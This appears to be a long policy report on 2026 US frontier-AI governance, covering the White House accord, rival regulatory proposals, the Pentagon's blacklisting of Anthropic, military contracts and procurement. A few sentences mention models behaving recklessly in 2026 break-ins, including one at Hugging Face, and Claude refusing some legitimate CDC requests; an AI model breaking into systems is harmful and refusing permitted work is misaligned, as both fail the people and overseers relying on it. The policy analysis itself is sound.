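### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that follows Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign. The text takes up a single page, with a second for the signatures, and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

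1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

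The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed has no legal force. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The four layers resemble a large company's financial controls, in which managers, internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee each check the level below. This can work well for ordinary mistakes. But a listed company also has to publish audited accounts, follow established standards and face a regulator if it lies. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board, so the company still decides what to do about the findings.

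In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) contrasts two reactions to the accord. Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as a success, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both men could be satisfied because one passage in the accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but that the companies commit to them regardless.

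Amodei can point to the first half, because outside evaluation was the first step of his September plan. He could now tell Congress that six companies had accepted it and that the White House had left room for a law. For Sacks the second half matters more, because companies that already do all this don't need a regulator to make them. The accord sets no date for the government to judge whether self-policing has worked, so neither man can prove the other wrong.

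### Who could block a release?

The leading companies proposed binding rules of their own in 2026, and the plans differ most in what happens when a test goes badly.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who could block a release | Could anyone stop training or internal use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | CAISI, the federal testing centre, and assessors it certifies | Nobody except the developer | No |
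| Anthropic's framework (June) | Independent evaluators | The government | No, it covers deployment |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Nobody at first, because reviews would be voluntary | The body could coordinate a slowdown |
| Amodei's five principles (November) | Government agencies or outside organisations they license | The government | Yes, the government |

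On July 14 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would share new models with the body up to 30 days before release, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports. It would test the models for dangerous abilities and check whether users could get past their safeguards. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* adds that it would cover open and closed models from the United States and abroad. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

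Peers noted in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who praised the idea. The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC would oversee the new body under that plan because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to this kind of organisation.

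The comparison with FINRA makes the plan's first stage sound stronger than it would be. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A developer that disliked a voluntary body's findings could leave. Hassabis wanted the body to begin work within months and gain authority later, and Axios reported that its voluntary reviews could eventually become binding rules. Starting with voluntary reviews is quicker than waiting for Congress, but the companies would have to agree to the stricter stage after learning what they stood to lose from it.

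**OpenAI's national requirements.** OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to evaluate severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report incidents, protect their model weights and pay for a yearly independent audit. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

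That last rule protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it also benefits them if the bureaucracy stays weak. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reports that senior officials fired a new head of CAISI, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm. An agency in that state would miss its deadlines, and companies would release their models untested.

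The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation in California, criticised the blueprint for depending on measurements and definitions that do not exist. OpenAI uses the phrase "severe risk" to trigger evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability, but does not define it. The institute pointed to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. All the proposals have this problem to some extent, but it is worse when the regulator would develop the missing measurements with the companies it will measure.

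By September OpenAI's language was stronger. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quotes Lehane as writing that "the prospect of AI-accelerated AI development demands more than voluntary commitments." The new list included evaluation gates before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a gate might only require a company to finish the tests, or it might let someone block deployment. The value of the requirement would depend on which kind it is, and the blueprint took the first approach.

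Anthropic's June framework would let the government "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines that rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) described this as an aviation regulator for AI that could block releases from its first day. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, however, allows policymakers to start with a lighter approach and adapt it as models advance.

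Amodei's November version goes considerably further:

1. A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, with disclosure of serious incidents
2. Mandatory testing, with government power to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk
3. Embedded evaluators at every frontier developer
4. A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, possibly the 60 to 90 day wait before a much stronger model can help build its successors
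5. Rules on how fast capabilities may advance across the industry

For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds that a model may not cross without matching safeguards, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, and thinks they are the most far-reaching part of the essay. However, a threshold is harder to check than computing power, which the government could measure from outside a company by counting chips.

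The power to stop training fits the dangers the companies now describe, since a regulator that could act only at release would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. But it is a lot of power to give an administration that might dislike a particular company, so Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every safety rule.

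A bill in Congress from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would divide this power differently. It would require private verifiers to monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its release, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports the bill. A judge is harder for the White House to pressure than an agency, but would probably need more time and would depend on experts to explain the evidence.

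### Four appeals in one week

Amodei published his principles on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind commented publicly within hours.

Altman and Brockman published an essay on OpenAI's shared safety thresholds, which would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. The same week, Microsoft's Suleyman said in an interview that "there is no path forward without regulation".

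The appeals sound alike, but only Amodei names someone who could stop a company. Parekh points out that the OpenAI essay gives the government no role and includes no waiting period or enforcement. In July, by contrast, Altman had wanted the government to have the tools for slowing down and to decide whether to use them, according to Axios. Burnham's principle is so broad that almost any company could agree to it. Zuckerberg, for instance, could accept that humans must control AI and still argue that the market will ensure this.

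VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Karpf had warned in September against letting the industry set its own pace, arguing that technology develops in whatever direction makes money unless regulation changes the incentives. The companies are not solely to blame for the delay, because they don't control Congress, but they can choose which bills their lobbyists support and which candidates their executives fund.

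### What the government did without being asked

The Trump administration opposes most AI regulation, but in 2026 it intervened more directly than any state had. In early June Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reported that OpenAI published its blueprint a day later, which proposed mandatory tests but no power to block releases.

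On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that these steps amount to a licensing system in practice.

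Congress designed export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, so they offer no obvious test of whether a model is safe enough to release. A company can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every developer alike. This particularly worried Anthropic, which had also been in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework.

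These events weaken the argument that the United States must choose between regulation and freedom for developers. The government has already blocked models, and a law could at least define the grounds for a block, how long it could last, and how a company could appeal. The events also help explain why Anthropic, which had just lost 19 days of sales of its best models, asks for both a stronger regulator and a stricter procedure.

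In the summer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating possible consumer protection violations, and in mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and could force changes to the design of its models.

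The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI law. A company that publishes a safety promise and quietly ignores it might be deceiving its customers, so the agency could enforce a voluntary commitment. The drawback is that this could encourage companies to make vague promises, which carry less legal risk than specific ones.

### Who would the rules burden?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. He argued that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

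He is right that fixed costs burden smaller companies more. Suppose audits, evaluators and paperwork cost a developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 4% for a company with revenue of $500 million. A start-up with $5 million could not pay it.

Start-ups would usually be exempt from such rules. Anthropic's June framework covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. SB 53 also reserves its main duties for companies above $500 million in revenue. Start-ups still dispute that revenue limits free them from the burden, according to a Lawfare article on Amodei's ideas about regulation. For example, a large customer might demand the same audit from every supplier. The rules are probably hardest on companies just above the thresholds,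 which have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic and Google with a small fraction of their money.

VandeHei and Allen answer Sacks by noting that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A rule that exempts every small developer can't address that danger, but extending it to all of them would make it much more like the rule Sacks describes.

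Anthropic already hosts embedded evaluators and publishes risk assessments, so it would cost the company little if the law required both.

The proposed speed limit would apply to models "with significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones, so it would mostly restrict whoever is ahead. A 60 to 90 day wait would be at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself, and competitors could use the time to catch up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the 14 days could grow. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to propose this rule.

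OpenAI's blueprint would restrict the company much less than its November proposal could. OpenAI already does most of what the blueprint requires, and it would keep the final decision on releases and gain protection from stricter state laws. The blueprint's yearly audit would burden the smallest covered companies most. The November proposal's limits on superintelligence would affect the most advanced developers first, but only if somebody enforced them.

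Google would be comfortable with Hassabis's plan too, at least while taking part is voluntary. If the body tests whether users can get past a model's safeguards, a closed model has a fair chance of passing, but almost any open-weight model would fail because users can remove its safeguards. Binding rules based on that test would hurt companies that publish their weights, such as Meta and Mistral, much more than Google, which keeps its best models closed.

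Companies that oppose new rules also have interests. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, invests in AI start-ups that would rather not pay for audits. An industry can capture regulation by keeping it weak or by making it expensive to comply with. A legislator can judge a company's proposal partly by asking which clause the company would most like to remove. For Anthropic, that is probably the speed limit. OpenAI's blueprint contains no clause that would burden OpenAI nearly as much.

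## How do these differences affect what governments and businesses buy?

Governments also influence AI developers by choosing whose models to buy and on what terms. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, turned against Anthropic because the company would not allow two military uses of Claude. This is the best-documented case of a developer losing a customer over a safety policy, because the lawsuits that followed made the negotiators' emails public. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, the emails show that the two sides were fighting over limits on use, not access to Claude.

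### Two exceptions to a military contract

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these two limits or see how the Department was using Claude.

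In autumn 2025, while discussing a new military platform for Claude, the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because, it said, Congress had not written the law with AI in mind. Amodei also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

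Two episodes made officials more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

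Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to the government.

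Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth formally signed it on March 3, yet on March 4 Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal.

### What contractors may still do

A supply chain risk is normally a supplier that might let an enemy spy on or sabotage military systems. Officials took several overlapping measures against Anthropic, and the broadest failed in court.

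| Measure | Effect | Position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order of February 27 | Federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | A federal judge in California blocked it |
| Hegseth's order of February 27 | Military contractors may do no business at all with Anthropic | The same judge blocked it |
| Designation under section 3252, a procurement law | Nobody may supply Claude for national security systems | The same judge set it aside |
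| Designation under a 2018 supply chain security law | Contractors may not use Claude on Defense Department work | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

An aircraft manufacturer can therefore use Claude for its work on a passenger jet but not on a military one. Under Hegseth's original order, it could not have used Claude for either. Taken literally, that order would also have stopped Amazon and Google, which both supply the military, from renting computers to Anthropic. Anthropic depends on rented computers and might not have survived that.

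Even the narrower ban is inconvenient for contractors, who have to find out where they and their suppliers use Claude. A cautious company with little military work may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere. Industry Trade Associations (2026), a group of technology lobbies that includes TechNet, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

The Department itself took months to move off Anthropic. In early March it gave its own offices 180 days to do so, which ran out at the start of September. On September 10 its technology chief said 90% of its classified AI work had moved (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

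### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Its challenge to the other measures went before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, which paused the measures in that case until the court could decide whether they were legal. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that the judge wrote that the Department could simply stop using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Lin thought the stated reasons were probably "pretextual" and the real motive was retaliation. The order did not make the Department buy from Anthropic, and Lin (2026) wrote that the Department remained free to move to other suppliers.

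On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of technology during a war. Anthropic was therefore shut out of defence contracts but could still work with other agencies.

The courts also disagreed in their final rulings. On August 27, Lin decided that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its opinions and denied it a fair process. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department.

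The courts were applying different definitions. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system or maliciously change it. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that this needs no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, the narrower law.

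The two courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over the models the military uses. The district court found it undisputed that the company can't see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Department will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic decides how to train each one. Anthropic answers that the Department and its cloud suppliers test every new model before they use it, and can refuse it. That answer is good but incomplete, since testers can miss problems. Anthropic's own tests did not predict how recklessly its models would behave in the break-ins of 2026.

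The weakness in the Department's argument is that every developer trains its own models. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and said the difference was trust. If openly asking for limits makes a supplier untrustworthy, suppliers have a reason to hide their reservations, which would leave the Department worse off.

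The courts' views on free speech are harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging largely the same events. Lin noted that officials had publicly attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and kept negotiating with it after calling it a threat. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but concluded that the Department excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

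Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" has to mean something deceptive because it appears in the law near words like "sabotage". Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20 Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according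 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and coverage of the autumn filings mentions no settlement.

The government never fully stopped working with Anthropic. In April, Amodei discussed the Mythos model with senior White House officials. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it, according to press reports cited in the district court's order.

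### From avoiding the military to competing for it

The companies now competing for military work used to place stricter limits on it. In 2018, after staff protests, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage, and it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024.

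OpenAI removed that wording, and by the end of 2024 it was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies in November 2024. That month Anthropic announced that it would provide Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a software company that supplies the military. Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025. By July the Department had offered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

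Anthropic was an early and willing military supplier, and its dispute with the Department concerned only two of many uses. The contract would have brought in at most $100 million a year, about 4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was earning the contract's full value of $200 million about every 26 hours.

### What the others accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic. It published parts of the contract and soon amended them after criticism. Outsiders know less about the other agreements. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) relied on records that *The Intercept* had to sue to obtain. The table uses OpenAI's published terms and press reports for xAI (February 2026) and Google (April 2026).

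| Developer | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | How the limits work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (refused) | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | Contract only |
| OpenAI | Not where law or Department policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | Contract, plus cloud-only use, OpenAI's own safeguards and cleared OpenAI staff |
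| Google | Not intended without appropriate human oversight | Not intended without appropriate human oversight | Contract, with no right to veto lawful decisions |
| xAI | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | No reported limits beyond the law |

OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's two concerns, but the companies' contract terms differ, most of all on weapons. Anthropic's limit would have applied even if the law allowed a fully autonomous attack, while OpenAI's applies only where law or policy already requires a human to be in control. The Department's policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and extra review by senior officials. OpenAI argues that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Department could not weaken the limit by rewriting its policy.

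On surveillance, the amended contract comes closer to what Anthropic wanted. US agencies can legally buy location records and other personal data that they might need a warrant to collect themselves, and AI makes it much easier to combine these records into a profile of one person. OpenAI's amendment explicitly covers purchased data. But its limit is tied to "applicable laws" and to intentional surveillance, so lawyers could still argue about what it forbids.

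OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It runs its models in the cloud with its own safeguards, while Anthropic handed over a model it could no longer change. If the danger is that a supplier could interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement seems riskier. In a leaked memo that the district court describes, Amodei dismissed the promised safeguards as "safety theater". Whether he is right depends on whether OpenAI would let them block something the Department considers lawful. Altman was fairly clear about who decides when he spoke to staff in March about American strikes on Iran and the operation in Venezuela. "You don't get to weigh in on that," he told them, according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt.

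Google's wording is even weaker, because saying what a system is "not intended for" does not clearly prohibit those uses. All three agreements let the Department initially decide what is lawful, which was the main thing the Department wanted from Anthropic.

### May a supplier limit what a government does?

The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide when the country uses force, and can remove them if they decide badly, but voters have no such control over Amodei. The two limits may be popular, but a company that can impose them can also impose others, and the next supplier might forbid work on nuclear deterrence or help for a particular ally. Modern military operations depend on chips, networks, cloud services and models from many companies, and if each added its own conditions, the armed forces could do only what every supplier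 approved of.

Soldiers also need to know in advance that their equipment will work. The D.C. Circuit took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company that becomes essential to a mission while keeping control over lawful uses.

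Anthropic's case starts from the fact that a contract needs two willing parties, so the government normally has no right to buy something its maker won't sell. A manufacturer that thinks its product will fail at a task also has good reason to say so, and Anthropic knows more than the Department about how Claude fails. Anthropic wrote the limits into the contract openly, so the Department could have chosen another supplier.

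A requirement that uses be "lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The officials who want to do something are usually the first to judge whether it is legal, and in classified work a court may never review their judgement. Congress can take years to respond to a new technology. Until it does, a company's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to a use that most voters would reject if they knew about it.

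Both arguments have strong and weak points. The Department is right that it can't run operations if it has to phone a supplier for permission. If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic's offer of real-time exceptions was a mistake, because it turned two fixed rules into something much more like a veto. A rule without exceptions would have been stricter but more predictable, so the Department could have planned around it.

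But a government that loses one supplier can still act. Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had "many other vendors to choose from", and it moved its work to them. As long as any capable developer accepts all lawful uses, another's refusal only delays the government and perhaps leaves it with a somewhat worse system. Developers could block a use only if all the leading ones refused it. Supporters of such limits hope this will happen. The Department wants to prevent it, which helps explain why officials punished Anthropic when they could have just let the contract go.

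The punishment is the hardest part to defend. Even Lin, who ruled against the Department, accepted that it could choose its own AI supplier. By going further, the government warned other companies that they could lose non-military business if they negotiated over limits. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticised officials for accusing businesses of being security threats on flimsy grounds. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed briefs supporting Anthropic, although their own organisations had reason to stay out of the case.

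Congress could settle much of this by deciding which autonomous weapons and which kinds of AI surveillance are legal. Elected officials would then set the limits, as the Department says they should, and those limits would apply equally to xAI and Anthropic.

### Civilian agencies and Grok

Agencies with no military role also moved to drop Claude because Trump ordered them to, not because they had found a fault in it. Within a week the Treasury had removed it, the Department of Health and Human Services was disabling it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had told staff to remove it from view. Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over limits, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

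The written rules for US federal purchasing are mostly about accuracy, bias and value for money, and they don't require a developer to have a safety framework or admit outside evaluators. Guidance from the White House budget office in April 2025 tells agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and to prefer American AI. Agencies must also test AI and assess its effects before using it in decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and that December the budget office told them to ask suppliers for documents such as model cards and acceptable use policies. A government that insisted on detailed system cards could improve disclosure without a new law.

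In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the government, proposed standard terms that would require AI suppliers to allow any lawful government use of their models. The terms would extend the Pentagon's demand to civilian work, where a supplier might want to forbid, for example, refusing someone benefits based only on its model's output.

The suppliers have differed little on price, because in 2025 they all charged almost nothing to win federal users. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1, Google 47 cents per agency and xAI 42 cents.

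xAI's place on the list drew the most objections. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and about a week later the Pentagon announced xAI's agreement. That August a coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen asked the budget office to keep Grok out of government, arguing that it failed the administration's own tests of truthfulness and neutrality. The groups asked again after Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children around the start of 2026. By then Hegseth had announced that Grok would join the military's networks.

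Several governments abroad reacted to the images by investigating Grok or blocking it for a time. The US government, the largest public buyer of AI, gave xAI classified work in the same month that Anthropic lost its own. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later gave Anthropic the highest grade of nine companies and xAI an F. The US government therefore did not reward a good safety record in 2026. It chose suppliers that accepted its terms, and how carefully they tested their models seems to have counted little for or against them.

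### Europe's worry about American suppliers

Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not have happened in the same way in Europe. European governments would still have to answer the underlying question for themselves, because the European Union's AI Act does not cover defence.

Their more immediate concern is that a decision in Washington could cut them off. Export controls took Anthropic's best models off the market in June, which showed how quickly this can happen. There was an earlier scare in 2025, when the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied having stopped its services to the court, but the court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative.

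If a government wants a model nobody abroad can withdraw, it can run an open-weight model on its own computers or buy from a European company. Mistral offers both options. Its framework agreement with France's armed forces ministry lets the military run Mistral's models on French infrastructure.

This kind of independence can conflict with other safety goals. Mistral came last in the same index that ranked Anthropic first, and it publishes little about its models' dangerous capabilities. A ministry that runs a Mistral model itself can remove some of the risk by testing it and deciding who uses it. But few ministries have the staff to repeat the tests that Anthropic or OpenAI runs before a release. European buyers could make it a condition of the contract that Mistral run those tests. Mistral would have a strong reason to agree, because it depends on public customers more than its American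 rivals do.

### What businesses buy on

There is little good evidence about whether businesses care how safe a developer is. The available surveys mostly come from investors, have small samples and ask about "security" or "reliability", which for a business usually means that the model won't leak company data or make expensive mistakes. A bank can care a lot about both without asking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

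Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and concluded that they chose models based on performance, not price. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. By December the firm put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40%, ahead of OpenAI's 27% and Google's 21%, and attributed much of that lead to coding. If that is right, Anthropic had both the best safety grade and the most business, but it won that business largely because its models wrote good software.

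A model that follows instructions and admits mistakes is both safer and more useful to a programmer, so some of Anthropic's alignment research may have won customers who never thought of it as safety. This fits the idea that markets reward safety, but only for the kind that customers notice in their daily work.

Safety measures can also hinder customers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result. A less important customer might have received less help and gone elsewhere without telling anyone, so such lost sales are hard to count.

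The Pentagon dispute is the clearest case of a safety policy both driving customers away and attracting them. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it had a strong incentive to estimate high because it was suing. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was still about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so most customers evidently stayed. The claimed loss could still be real, because revenue might have grown even faster without the designation.

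Consumers moved in the other direction, at least for a few days. After OpenAI announced its military agreement, almost four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on February 28 as on the previous day, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Some people who downloaded Claude wanted to reward Anthropic's refusal, though others may have just heard of it for the first time because the president had denounced its maker. App downloads are also weak evidence about businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue and take longer to change supplier.

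Anthropic's growth among businesses began well before the dispute. Ramp, which issues payment cards to companies, found that almost 25% of its customers were paying for Anthropic's products in February 2026, up from about 4% a year earlier. The dispute became headline news only at the end of that month, so most of the rise can't have been a response to it.

The designation affected some customers much more than others, so researchers could use it to get better evidence. They could compare how much defence contractors and similar companies without military work spent on Claude before and after March 2026. A drop only among the contractors would measure the sales lost to the legal ban. A rise among the others, beyond what Anthropic's new models would explain, would suggest that some businesses approved of its refusal. Anthropic and the cloud companies that resell Claude have the sales records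 needed for this comparison but have not published one.
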